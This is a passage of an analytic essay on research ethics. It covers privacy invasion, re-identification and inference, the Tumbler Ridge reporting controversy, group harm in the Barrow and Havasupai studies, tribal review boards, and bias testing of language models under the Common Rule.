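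The most famous invasion of privacy in social research is Laud Humphreys's study of men who met for sex in public toilets, published as *Tearoom Trade* in 1970. Humphreys, then a graduate student in sociology in St. Louis, acted as the men's lookout to watch them. He noted their license plates and identified them through official records. About a year later, he changed his appearance, visited fifty of them at home and interviewed them for what he said was a health survey. More than half of his subjects were married.

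The sex was a crime in Missouri, so Humphreys's list of names could have led to arrests, divorces and dismissals. He guarded it carefully, and as far as anyone knows it never got out. He kept the men's confidentiality and probably caused them no informational harm, but he invaded their privacy twice, once in the toilets and again on their doorsteps, and exposed them to a serious risk. His defenders could point to a real benefit, since the book made the men look much less dangerous than the public supposed, but he never asked the men whether that was worth the risk.

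The Public Health Service announced that the federal rules covered social research more than three years before *Tearoom Trade* came out. The book therefore can't explain that coverage, although people often cite it as a reason for the rules.

Privacy has stayed in the rules because the National Commission's definition of a human subject included the words "identifiable private information". The department's 1979 draft left out "private". Several people complained that the draft definition would cover history, journalism and biography, and the Department of Health and Human Services' *Final Regulations Amending Basic HHS Policy* (1981) restored the word.

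The final text treats two kinds of information as private. The first is information about behaviour in a setting where a person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording. The second is information that a person has given for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record. Either kind counts only if the researcher knows who the person is or can readily find out.

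Humphreys's study shows how much depends on the word "reasonably". Anyone could walk into a park toilet, which suggests that it was a public place, but men who post a lookout plainly expect that no outsider is watching. The license plates are also hard to classify. Anyone on the street can see a plate, but the owner gave the authorities his name and address so that he could drive, and he would hardly expect a sociologist to use those records to find him.

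### The 1979 dispute over surveys

In the National Commission's 1976 survey, three of 2,039 research projects, or about one in 680, reported a breach of confidentiality that had harmed or embarrassed a subject. Like the survey's low count of harmful behavioural projects, this figure includes only what researchers noticed and reported. Breaches are especially easy to miss, since a man who is turned down for a job seldom learns that the reason was something he once told a research interviewer.

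In the spring and early summer of 1979, officials at the department (then still HEW) argued over whether boards needed to review surveys at all, a dispute Schrag reconstructs from their memos. Peter Hamilton, the deputy general counsel, wrote that "most surveys are innocuous" and that making boards read them all would distract them from riskier work. He wanted to exclude all anonymous surveys, and any others that avoided sensitive topics such as sex, drugs, crime and family planning.

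The health agencies disagreed. Gerald Klerman, who ran the agency for alcohol, drug abuse and mental health, warned that a leak about someone's childhood behaviour problems or mental illness could stigmatize them for life. NIH added that disclosures could damage people's job prospects, family relationships and credit. Neither Klerman nor NIH named a study in which this had happened.

Klerman's worry was still sensible. A list of disturbed children could harm them as adults, and few of those who lost a job because of it would find out why. But this shows only that such harm is possible. The department had to decide whether it was common or severe enough to justify reading thousands of harmless questionnaires.

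The lawyers also doubted that a review board was the right tool, and suggested that lighter rules on confidentiality might be enough. The health agencies replied that nothing else could provide all the protections of board review, but again gave no example of a board that had prevented a leak. In a later memo, Charles McCarthy, the head of the department's research protections office, argued that there were few documented abuses because the policy was working. As with the 1976 survey, the number could have been low because review worked or because the research was safe anyway. To find out, the department could have compared reviewed surveys with unreviewed ones, such as commercial polls, but Schrag describes no such comparison.

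Critics outside the government thought review itself had drawbacks. In 1975 the board at MIT told a researcher he couldn't interview Boston activists who were breaking the law to oppose school busing, because someone might use the interviews against them. His colleague Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist, was outraged that a university would block research on such an important subject. The board was right about the danger, since prosecutors can demand a researcher's notes, but the activists were adults who could have weighed it for themselves.

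Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's board, accepted that talking to researchers could hurt people but argued that a free society had to live with most of that harm. He proposed that research on competent adults should need no review unless it involved deceit, intrusion on the subject's person, or withholding resources the subject was used to or needed. Under this test, a board would have reviewed Humphreys's study, because he lied to the men he interviewed, but not a study by a psychologist who openly asks nurses about their drug errors and records their names. The test seems too lenient to me, because nurses who agree to the interview can't check how well she will guard her files.

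### One interview study under two rules

The 1981 rule was a compromise. The department accepted that there was "no evidence of adverse consequences" from past surveys and observation, and very little evidence of any risk except a breach of confidentiality. It exempted interviews and surveys unless all of these conditions held:

1. The researcher recorded the answers in a way that could identify the subjects.
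2. The answers, if they got out, could reasonably put a subject at risk of criminal or civil liability, or damage his finances or employability.
3. The research dealt with sensitive aspects of the subject's own behaviour, such as illegal conduct, drug use, sex or drinking.

The 1991 text, which became the Common Rule, dropped the third condition and expanded the second to include damage to reputation. Schrag counts 28 words removed and two added ("or reputation").

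To see what those words did, suppose a researcher interviews people at a factory in a small town and keeps their names. She asks current workers what they think of their managers and retired workers what they think of their old workmates. The results are as follows:

| Interview | 1981 text | 1991 text |
|---|---|---|
| Current workers on their managers, with names | Exempt | Needs review |
| Retired workers on their old workmates, with names | Exempt | Needs review |
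| Current workers on their own drinking at work, with names | Needs review | Needs review |
| Any of these, with nothing that identifies the person | Exempt | Exempt |

A worker who calls her manager incompetent in a research interview could lose her job if her answers were disclosed. The 1981 text still exempted the interview, because its third condition for review was that the research deal with sensitive aspects of the subject's own behaviour, and an opinion of one's boss isn't one. After that condition was removed, the risk to her job was enough to require review.

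The retired worker has no job to lose, and nobody will sue him for saying that his workmates were a bit lazy, but his neighbours may stop speaking to him. The interview needs review under the 1991 text only because that text includes the word "reputation".

There is a good case for the first change, because how sensitive a topic sounds is a poor guide to how much harm a leak would do. A leaked insult to the boss may well do more harm than a leaked admission about beer. But the officials who drafted the change gave no reason for it when they published it in 1986. The word "reputation" came from a public comment. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (1991) records an objection that the word was subjective and hard to define, and a suggestion to replace it with "professional and sociological damage". The drafting committee kept "reputation",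 and answered criticism of the exemptions in general by saying that they were "sufficiently clear".

The earlier rules on exempting interviews were unclear, since almost any frank opinion could embarrass somebody. The current Common Rule is less strict and lets interviews with named people remain exempt after a limited review of privacy safeguards. But researchers often can't decide for themselves whether their work is exempt, because the Department of Health and Human Services advised in 1995 that someone else should.

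### Public data and missing names

The last row of the table has a weakness. If the factory has only one retired crane driver, the whole town will know who is speaking even if the researcher leaves out his name. Some commenters on the 1991 text similarly objected that studies of sensitive matters could endanger subjects even when the records contained no identifying details, but the committee kept the exemption.

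The rules for existing data had the same weakness. Under the 1981 text, a study of existing records was exempt if the records were publicly available, or if the researcher wrote down nothing that identified the people in them. The department thought other laws protected privacy well enough in such cases. The exemption made sense when records were on paper, because notes without names were of little use to anyone prying into a particular person's life. It also let historians read old newspapers without asking a board for permission.

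The approach works badly for large datasets. In 2008 a group of sociologists released data from the Facebook profiles of more than 1,600 students, a whole class at one American college, under the title *Tastes, Ties, and Time*. The data included the students' friendships, backgrounds and favourite books, music and films. The researchers had permission from Facebook and the college, but not from the students. They removed the students' names and didn't name the college. Michael Zimmer, a scholar of information ethics, soon identified the college as Harvard from the public description of the data, without opening the data itself.

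Knowing the college makes it much easier to find individuals. Suppose the file lists each student's home state, ethnicity and subject, and only one student from Montana is studying folklore. Although no single column identifies her, anyone who knows her, or can look her up, can use her state and subject together to find her row and read everything else in it.

It was also doubtful whether the profiles had been public. The researchers had used assistants at the college to collect them, and at that time a student could show a profile to others at the college and hide it from everyone else. An assistant might have copied a page that a stranger couldn't see. Even if no student suffered from the release, it took away students' choice about who saw what, and the researchers couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

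Re-identification recovers something that was already in the file, while inference can produce a fact, or what looks like one, that nobody gave the researcher. In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, of Stanford University, reported that they had trained software to guess sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, it picked out the gay man 81 percent of the time. For women, the figure was 71 percent. The software was more accurate when it had five photographs of each person.

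These figures are easy to misread because most people are not gay. Wang and Kosinski tested the software on 1,000 men, 70 of whom were gay. Of the 100 men it ranked most likely to be gay, only 47 were. Critics also argued that it was detecting grooming, glasses and camera angles more than facial features.

None of this makes the method safe. In a country that jails gay men, the police might accept a list that is only half right, and the 53 men wrongly listed as gay would be in danger too. Confidentiality would not protect them, since they never confided anything.

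A definition of human subjects probably couldn't have dealt with this. The people in the photographs had posted them on a dating site and stated whom they wanted to meet, so the study revealed little about them. The danger was to people outside the study, whose photographs someone might run through similar software. Some of that danger falls on gay people as a group, and most of it comes from later uses of the method, which US boards are told not to consider.

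Language models have made it easier to re-identify people and infer personal details about them. Research in 2025 and 2026 found that models can often guess a writer's age, job or home town from ordinary posts, and can sometimes connect an anonymous account to a real person by matching small details across websites. A model can do to thousands of people what a skilled investigator could always do to one. The Zurich researchers had already used guesses about personal details on Reddit.

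The words "readily" and "identifiable" are hard to apply because data can become easier to trace over time. A file that nobody could readily trace to individuals in 2015 may be easy to trace now, even though its contents have not changed. The revised Common Rule requires the agencies that share it to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years. This helps with new studies but does not protect data that researchers have already released.

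Boards would do better to look at what the researcher plans to produce than to extend review to all public data about people, which would require a student to get approval to analyse speeches or read old blogs. A study that labels each blogger as probably depressed creates new facts about people, unlike one that counts how often bloggers mention the weather, so a board should look at the labelling study even if every post is public and no file contains a name.

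### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Keeping information secret can also endanger people. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. She had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT months earlier. OpenAI's systems had flagged her account, and its staff had reviewed and banned it in June 2025 but did not tell the police. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she then opened another account and carried on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

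OpenAI now faces 38 lawsuits in a US federal court. *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal who were at the school allege that the company made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. The provincial government is also suing. It claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026).

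A call to the police might have prevented the attack at Tumbler Ridge, or officers might have visited, found nothing they could act on and left. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits brought by victims and families. In a separate case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known about Tumbler Ridge, because staff had looked at the attacker's account, although a person who talks about violence may not be planning it.

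The best argument against reporting people readily is that dangerous users are so rare. Suppose ten of a company's ten million users are planning an attack, and an automated filter catches nine of them but also flags one in a thousand of the others. The company would have a list of nine dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones, many of them writing thrillers or describing their fears. Sending all those names to the police would do a great deal of informational harm and make the nine hard to find.

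But OpenAI was past that stage. People, not just a filter, had reviewed the account and thought it serious enough to ban. It can still make sense to set a lower threshold for banning than for reporting, because losing an account is a much smaller harm than having armed police at the door. But a ban does little to protect others if the user can open a second account, and OpenAI has said it found this user's second account only after her name became public.

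Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard, discusses OpenAI's reasoning in *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), an interview published by CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups. OpenAI says the activity did not meet its threshold for telling the police at the time, but that it would report the same activity under its revised criteria. The plaintiffs allege that some staff wanted to report it and that the company's leaders overruled them. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, but Machado points out that this number doesn't show how many real threats the company missed or how many harmless people it reported.

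Privacy has also come up since the shooting, in a less sympathetic form. In September, Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reported that the company had refused to share the chat history with the province. OpenAI is also fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In the US case, OpenAI cited the province's privacy law as one reason to keep the chats sealed.

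On December 3 the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected that argument and ordered the release of most of the chats. She noted that no person or public body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in them. The user was dead, and the province wanted the chats made public. A company may have decent reasons to withhold its users' conversations, but here secrecy also protected OpenAI from scrutiny of what its chatbot had told the user.

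A company still has to decide what to do about a living user who might be dangerous. Machado proposes that the law set a clear threshold for reporting, with trained assessors for ambiguous cases and a direct route to the police for imminent threats. He also wants users to know when a company may share their conversations, and he wants some redress for people it wrongly flags.

Researchers already do something like this. Under the Common Rule, they must normally tell subjects how far they will keep identifying records confidential, so a psychologist who studies violent thoughts can say at the start that she will call the police if someone describes a plan to kill. Her subjects can then decide what to tell her, and calling the police would not betray them. But a warning doesn't help a novelist whom a company reports by mistake, and a user who is planning an attack may read it and keep the plan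 secret.

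## Harm to groups

Group harm is damage to people as members of a group, such as a town or tribe, and it can affect members who took no part in the study. A warning about confidentiality lets participants decide what to tell a researcher about themselves, but it doesn't protect the group's other members.

Suppose a sociologist interviews thirty people in a valley and reports that people there often cheat on disability claims. He names nobody and keeps his data secure. A nearby employer reads the report and stops hiring from the valley, so a woman who has never made a claim doesn't get a job. She has suffered the most familiar form of group harm, in which individual members face stigma or discrimination because of what outsiders believe about the whole group. The experts interviewed for *Thought leader perspectives on benefits and harms in precision medicine research* mostly described group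 harm this way. They worried about findings that reinforce existing stereotypes, and mentioned research on intelligence, crime and drug use.

The report might also defeat the valley council's bid to run its own clinic. The residents would then lose something they would have held in common, not individually. *An Ethics Framework for Big Data in Health and Research* defines group harm in this second way, as harm to a community's collective interests, which can include its land claims, its self-government and the standing of its origin stories. Individual consent works badly here because a resident can agree to risk her own reputation, but she can't agree to risk the clinic on everyone's behalf.

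A study can also distribute its burdens unfairly. If researchers keep returning to the valley because its people are poor and will answer questions for little money, but the resulting programmes all go to the city, the people of the valley have a complaint even if the findings are flattering. They may be wronged without being harmed, since the money might leave each person interviewed slightly better off. The Common Rule deals with this problem better than with stigma or damage to shared interests, because a board must check that subjects are selected equitably. The other two problems mostly affect people who are not subjects, and the risks a board weighs are risks to subjects.

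### The Barrow alcohol study

Barrow, now called Utqiaġvik, is a mostly Inupiat town on the north coast of Alaska. In 1979 the regional government, the North Slope Borough, wanted to know why so many people there were dying violently after drinking, and whether its programme of detaining drunk people worked. It hired Intersect, a Seattle consulting firm whose director had once been the minister of Barrow's Presbyterian church. Intersect hired a research centre in Philadelphia. Foulks, one of the researchers, describes the study in *Misalliances in the Barrow Alcohol Study* (1989).

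The team took a 10 percent sample of residents over 15 and interviewed 88 Inupiat about their drinking. It gave each a standard screening test for alcoholism and asked them to draw a person, then sorted the drawings by whether the figure looked Inupiat, which it treated as a sign of ethnic identity. Forty-one percent considered themselves excessive drinkers, 62 percent regularly got into fights when they drank, and 67 percent had frequent blackouts. The team also compared families by surname and found that half of the people with Inupiat surnames had spent time in detention for drunkenness, against 27 percent of those with European surnames.

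The sample was only 88 people, so the true share who thought they drank too much could easily have been anywhere from about 31 to 51 percent. The researchers had also not checked that their measures worked in this population, according to *Sobriety and alcohol use among rural Alaska Native elders*, a later study of drinking in the region.

People in Barrow had several chances to object before the results came out. In the autumn, an advisory group of mostly non-Native professionals complained that the draft report judged the Inupiat by outside standards, and warned that any mention of ancestry would cause trouble. In November, a steering committee of Inupiat leaders heard the findings, with slides and a translator, and seemed to accept them. Then the town's director of public health asked the researchers for numbers that would "startle the community". Intersect also hoped publicity would shock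 people into action. In January 1980, Intersect and the research centre sent the results to the press.

On January 22, two days before residents were to hear the findings at a town meeting, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Alcohol Plagues Eskimos". United Press International used the line "What We Have Here is a Society of Alcoholics". That line was untrue even by the team's own figures, since most of the people the team interviewed did not think they drank too much. The headlines were about Eskimos in general, although the team had spoken to only about one in ten adults in this one town.

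The borough announced that the press release had done the community irreparable harm, and its director of public safety lost his job. About 300 people packed into the church for the meeting and stayed for seven hours. A University of Alaska professor whom the borough hired to check the study called its estimates of how often people got drunk "ludicrous, both logically and statistically". In a commentary, Beauvais (1989) saw no reason for a press release about a study meant to help Barrow, unless the aim was to embarrass people into changing.

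Nobody seems to have measured whether Inupiat people lost jobs or got worse treatment from doctors and police because of the headlines. The evidence for shame and anger is much better, and *Sobriety and alcohol use* lists the study among the reasons many Alaska Natives still distrust researchers. The same article criticizes the fact that the findings reached the *New York Times* before they reached the community. Foulks, responding to an earlier version of that complaint, says the steering committee had heard the findings months before. Both are right, because telling the committee was not the same as telling the community. The committee's members were mostly older leaders who had fought for land rights and self-government, and younger leaders were largely absent. Foulks admits that the team mistook the views of its two committees for public opinion.

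Better protection of the subjects' privacy would not have reduced the harm. As far as anyone has reported, no subject's name became public, and the headlines would have been just as damaging if the team had destroyed its notes.

### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people whose village lies at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. They have very high rates of diabetes. Some have lost limbs to the disease, and others have had to leave the canyon for dialysis. In 1989 a member asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had worked with the tribe since 1963, whether he could find someone to help.

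Martin brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), Markow wanted to study schizophrenia as well. Martin told her the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, though he didn't rule it out, and she applied for a schizophrenia grant almost at once. (The case had not gone to trial, so the judges had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the tribe.)

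The researchers then asked for permission twice, in different terms. They met the Tribal Council several times in 1990 and got its approval for a diabetes study. *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (Burger, 2009) reports the tribe's allegation that the researchers never mentioned any other research. More than 200 people gave blood between 1990 and 1992. But the consent form that roughly 100 donors signed described research to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", according to a *New York Times* report reproduced in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010). Markow said she had kept the form simple because English was a second language for many donors.

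The diabetes project soon failed. In November 1991 Markow reported that there was too little genetic variation within the tribe to tie the disease to its members' genes. The blood stayed in a university freezer, and researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere used it for at least four doctoral dissertations and a number of papers. Their subjects included schizophrenia, inbreeding, and the theory that the ancestors of Native Americans migrated from Asia, which conflicts with the Havasupai belief that they originated in the canyon.

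In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, one of the few Havasupai who had gone to college, attended a student's dissertation defence and asked whether he had permission to use the tribe's blood. He didn't have a good answer. In May the tribe banished all the university's employees from its reservation, and the next year it sued, after offering to settle for $50 million. Tilousi and 51 others sued separately. A trial court threw out both cases because the plaintiffs had not explained in their letters how they arrived at the sums they wanted, but the Arizona Court of Appeals revived them in November 2008.

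The university's governing board settled in April 2010, after spending $1.7 million on the litigation. It paid $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, or about $17,000 each, and returned the 151 remaining samples. It also agreed to work with the tribe on health, education, economic development and engineering planning, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010).

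Markow has always denied wrongdoing. In *Dispute Over Use of DNA*, a letter to the *New York Times*, she points out that the university's review committee had approved studies of diabetes "and other medical disorders", that the donors signed forms, and that a federal judge dismissed several claims, including lack of informed consent. She adds that a state investigation found no misconduct. Her defence is fairly good for the schizophrenia research, which fits the wording of the form but not what the council says it approved. It is much weaker for the migration research, which concerned ancestry from Asia rather than a medical disorder.

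All three forms of group harm come up in the case, but the evidence for each is very different. The papers on inbreeding and schizophrenia could stigmatize anyone known to be Havasupai, whether or not they gave blood. There is no record of an employer or insurer using the papers. In a letter demanding money, the members' lawyers claimed that many of their clients had become afraid to visit the health clinic. If this is true, it may be the worst consequence, because the tribe has so much diabetes.

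The migration papers affected interests that the tribe's members share. Edmond Tilousi, the tribe's vice chairman, said that its origin in the canyon "is the basis of our sovereign rights", and some members feared for their land. Nobody appears to have used the papers against the tribe's title to its land, and a migration many thousands of years ago would be a poor argument against a reservation that dates from the nineteenth century. The damage to the tribe's origin stories is harder to dismiss. Some Havasupai already thought that their ancestors had probably come from Asia, and scientists would have kept saying so without these samples. But Rex Tilousi explained that the hurt came from hearing it when "your own blood says so". A true finding can still set back people's interests, and researchers had obtained this one from blood that people gave for another purpose.

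The burden fell on the tribe, which gave the blood, while the researchers got degrees and grants. In return, 15 tribe members took free summer courses, and Markow's grant paid for some nutrition classes that gradually ended.

Because the parties settled, no court decided what research a consent form like this one permits. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, called this unresolved issue "a bedeviling question" for genetics.

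### Tribal review and the 2018 Common Rule

Both teams used the usual remedy, community consultation, and it didn't prevent the harm. The Barrow team presented its findings to Inupiat leaders, but they didn't speak for everyone and had no power over the press release. The Arizona team got the Havasupai Tribal Council's approval, but the council couldn't control what happened to the blood once it left the canyon.

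Tribal review boards address the lack of power directly. Not all of them were a response to the Havasupai scandal. The Navajo Nation, for example, set up its board in the 1990s, before the lawsuits. According to *A framework for enhancing ethical genomic research with Indigenous communities*, researchers who want to work with a tribe may need approval from the tribe's own board, an Indian Health Service board or the tribal council, as well as from their university's board. Tribal boards can also require approval of every publication and presentation of the research, which goes well beyond the Common Rule.

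The Cherokee Nation's board has this kind of control over a trial of drug prevention programmes described in *Culturally Responsive Opioid and Other Drug Prevention for American Indian/Alaska Native People*. It is the trial's only review board, and the researchers must submit all their manuscripts to it. Even Emory University, the Nation's partner in the trial, must ask permission to look at the data.

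A board with those powers could have stopped the Barrow press release and refused the migration papers, or at least made researchers ask permission again before using the blood. That is a good reason to expect such review to work, but it rests on two old cases, and nobody has compared how often tribes with and without boards suffer this kind of harm. The drawbacks are easier to see. *Community Protections in American Indian and Alaska Native Participatory Research* reports that some researchers describe the process as so slow that it discourages them.

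The revised Common Rule strengthened tribes' position without mentioning group harm. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) includes tribal law among the state and local laws that can add protections for subjects. Geisinger's *Summary of Changes*, a hospital system's guide to the revision, shows the same addition in the sections on consent and on studies at several sites. The addition for studies at several sites matters most because the revision generally requires a study with several American sites to use a single board, which could have excluded tribal boards. The revision makes an exception where tribal law requires a separate review.

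Tribes had asked for more in their comments on the draft. *Tribal Nations*, an analysis by COGR and APLU, two associations of research universities, covers thirteen tribal responses. Most of the comments concerned the single board and the treatment of blood and tissue. The draft would have counted stored samples as human subjects even if nobody could tell whose they were. Tribal responses favoured the proposals on samples by about 70 percent to 30.

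The government dropped that idea. A human subject is still "a living individual", and researchers who strip the names from stored blood can still study the donors' origins without asking a board, unless tribal law or an agreement forbids it. The definition also leaves out the dead, and some of the blood that Tilousi and other Havasupai went to collect in 2010 came from relatives who had died. But the revision does require researchers who collect identifiable samples to tell donors whether they might remove the names and use the samples in other studies without asking them again, which might have helped in 1990.

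Tribal law also has limited reach, because many Native people live in cities, where a researcher can recruit them without entering a reservation or consulting a tribal council. Participants in *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* with Native people outside tribal jurisdiction suggested that urban Native organizations could oversee such studies under formal agreements. It is less clear whom those organizations would represent, since their clients may come from dozens of tribes that disagree with each other.

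### Whether every board should consider group harm

Unlike many other groups, a tribe has a government that can refuse research. Chapman, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research*, argue that these groups need protection too. They say that research on large datasets can do significant harm to groups, that researchers and boards could look for this harm in advance, and that the present rules don't require them to do so or to tell participants about it. They conclude that three parts of the Common Rule need reconsideration: how boards weigh risks and benefits, what researchers must disclose when they ask for consent, and when boards may waive consent.

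Genetic research on same-sex behaviour is a good test of the first premise. In 2019 an international team compared the DNA of about 477,000 people with their answers about whether they had ever had sex with someone of the same sex. The team found five genetic variants with a reliable but tiny link to the answers, and warned that nobody could use the results to predict an individual's behaviour. Within a few months a developer was selling an online test and claiming it could score how attracted a customer was to people of the same sex. The test went offline after scientists protested.

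The risk was foreseeable, because the researchers foresaw it and consulted gay advocacy groups about how to present the results. It is much less clear that harm followed. No victim of the online test is known, and the study did gay people some good by discrediting the idea of a single "gay gene". A misleading test could still endanger people in the same way as the software that guessed sexual orientation from photographs, but that danger comes from applying the findings, and US boards are instructed not to count such dangers. Some geneticists share the worry about careless reporting. *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* warns that current methods can confuse real genetic differences with quirks of medical records or study design, and that loose wording about group differences can cause social harm.

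The second premise, that participants don't hear about these risks, is plausible because the rule requires a description only of the reasonably foreseeable risks "to the subject". A researcher may add a paragraph about risks to gay people in general, but doesn't have to. Similarly, a board can waive consent for a study of old medical records if, among other things, the study poses minimal risk to the subjects, even if it could embarrass everyone else with the same disease.

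*Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025), an editorial in the same issue, agrees that researchers should prevent group harm but argues that consent forms are the wrong place to do it. Someone who declines is still exposed if other members of the group take part. If one gay man had kept his DNA out of the 2019 study, the researchers would have had one fewer record out of 477,000 and found the same variants, so he would have faced the same risk.

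This objection shows that disclosure can't protect people from group harm, but people also care about what they help to bring about. Floranda Uqualla, who had persuaded other Havasupai to give blood, felt ashamed when she learned what researchers had done with it. "I let my people down," she said. If the form had mentioned studies of the tribe's origins, she could have decided whether to recruit others knowing about them, though she would still have been exposed to the findings if others had signed. A warning can also prevent the harm in a small tribe, where members can discuss it and all refuse, but half a million strangers in a database can't easily do that.

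The group at risk can be hard to define. Waeiss and colleagues worry that researchers will use familiar social groups as stand-ins for the people they are studying, and that analysts can create new groups. The 2019 study asked about behaviour, so a warning to "gay participants" would have missed subjects who had once had sex with someone of the same sex but considered themselves straight. *Determining a role for Patient and Public Involvement and Engagement* describes how pooling genetic data in cancer research can sort patients into new groups by the variants they share. An insurer could charge such a group more, even though its members have never met and have no name for themselves.

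This difficulty is greater in some studies than in others. The Barrow team knew it was studying Inupiat, and compared them by ancestry and surname. When researchers choose a group in advance and plan to publish results about it, a board can fairly ask how those results might affect its members. A board can do much less about a group that researchers first identify in the data two years later.

A more uncomfortable problem is who gets to speak for the group. Leaders who can block a study can block one that their own members want. Some people in Barrow plainly needed someone to address the town's drinking. During a televised phone-in about the findings, one caller asked what to do about a former husband who harassed her when he was drunk, and another said, "My parents drink and I get scared". If embarrassed leaders could have blocked the study, these callers might have waited longer for help.

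Elected tribal governments have a better claim to decide than anyone else, since members can vote them out. A tribe that controls access to its land and data is also entitled to set conditions on that access. But a council with the power to approve publications could block criticism of its own clinics. No organization has such a strong claim to speak for all gay people or everyone with schizophrenia. For groups like these, a right to read the results early and publish a reply would prevent less harm than a veto, but it wouldn't let a few people silence the rest.

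Waeiss and colleagues also think boards already have too much to do. They describe members as poorly trained and sometimes unfamiliar with the regulations, and note that there is still no strong evidence that complying with boards protects participants. They would rather make researchers responsible, with help from schemes such as Stanford's separate review of research proposals. This is a strong argument against asking every board to investigate every group that a study might affect, but a weaker one against adding a single question for studies that compare named groups. That question would have been relevant in Barrow and would take most boards very little time.

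The journal published fifteen commentaries along with the editorial. In *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025), Chapman and her co-authors replied that their main aim had been to start a discussion about what, if anything, should be done. They thereby concede a good deal to the critics of new rules, but they can still make the more modest claim that researchers and boards should think about group harm systematically. Waeiss and colleagues don't really dispute that claim for researchers.

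### Bias tests and the groups they leave out

AI developers also have to decide which groups to worry about before they run a bias test, which compares how a model treats people from different groups. Testers often take the groups from discrimination law. For example, the widely used Bias Benchmark for QA (2022) covers nine categories, including race, religion, age and disability. Many of its questions describe two people, such as a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi by phone, and ask which of them was bad with technology. If the text doesn't reveal the answer, the model should say it can't tell. A model that keeps choosing the grandfather in such cases is relying on a stereotype.

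Legal categories are a sensible start because they reflect long experience of who suffers discrimination, but results depend heavily on how finely testers divide people. In 2025 Jiafu An and colleagues reported asking five language models to score about 361,000 made-up résumés, with names that suggested the applicant's race and sex. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. The differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. Companies have since replaced all five models, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but how testers group people still matters. If a model added two points for Black women and took two from an equal number of Black men, testers who compared scores only by race would miss both differences.

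A test's result can also depend on how the test signals the group. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning anyone's race, and asked for a verdict in a hypothetical trial. The models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7 percent of the time and the others 62.1 percent. When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the more recent models said mostly favourable things, so a test that used only the word "Black" would have passed them.

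In both experiments the researchers knew which group to look for. A model can also harm people who fit a pattern that nobody has named. Suppose a lender tests its model on 100,000 people who would all repay a loan. The model wrongly refuses 5 percent of the women, 5 percent of the men and 5 percent of every racial group, so it passes a test that compares error rates by sex and race. But it refuses 60 percent of the 500 people who applied from a shared phone after midnight, many of whom work night shifts. They account for 300 of the 5,000 wrong refusals, too few to show up in the averages for men or women.

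These applicants suffer as members of a group they don't know exists. The group has no reputation for the model to damage and no council for the lender to consult. People refused a loan can appeal individually, but each will probably attribute the refusal to bad luck. Community consultation works better where a community already exists. *Community-engaged artificial intelligence* describes a project in Alaska in which tribal health organizations and universities are using consultation to build models of air ambulance use in remote villages.

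The lender could search its own results for groups that fare badly, but twenty yes-or-no facts about each applicant can combine in more than a million ways. Most combinations will contain nobody, and some of the remaining groups will fare very badly by chance. A standard precaution is to search one half of the data and check any suspicious group in the other half. If the night-shift applicants fare just as badly there, the pattern is probably real. Someone still has to judge whether it is unfair. In this example it clearly is, because all of these applicants would have repaid, but a real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

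## Effects on society, and the rule that excludes them

The night-shift workers in that example lose out when the lender uses its model. Research on people can do harm in the same way, when someone acts on a published study and harms people who never heard of it. US review boards leave most of this harm out of their decisions because of one sentence in the Common Rule, the long-range effects exclusion.

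Suppose an economist wants to know whether unemployed people find work faster if the benefits office checks on them every week. She recruits 400 claimants. For six months, the office checks on half of them weekly and stops payments to anyone who misses two checks. If one man misses two because of a late bus and then can't pay his rent, the study has harmed him, and a board has to consider that risk in advance. But if the checks work, the government may impose them on two million other claimants, some of whom may lose their homes, and under the exclusion the board should ignore that risk.

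### The exclusion, phrase by phrase

The sentence belongs to the criterion in section 46.111 that has boards weigh the risks of a study against its benefits and the importance of the knowledge. These are its main phrases, in the wording that the Department of Health and Human Services adopted in 1981:

- "Should not consider" is weaker than it could have been. A board "shall determine" that a study meets the criteria for approval, so one could read "should not" as mere advice. But the sentence before it, which limits boards to the risks and benefits of the research itself, uses "should" as well, and a board can hardly treat that as optional. Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *International Scope of Biomedical Research Ethics Review*, class the exclusion as a prohibition.
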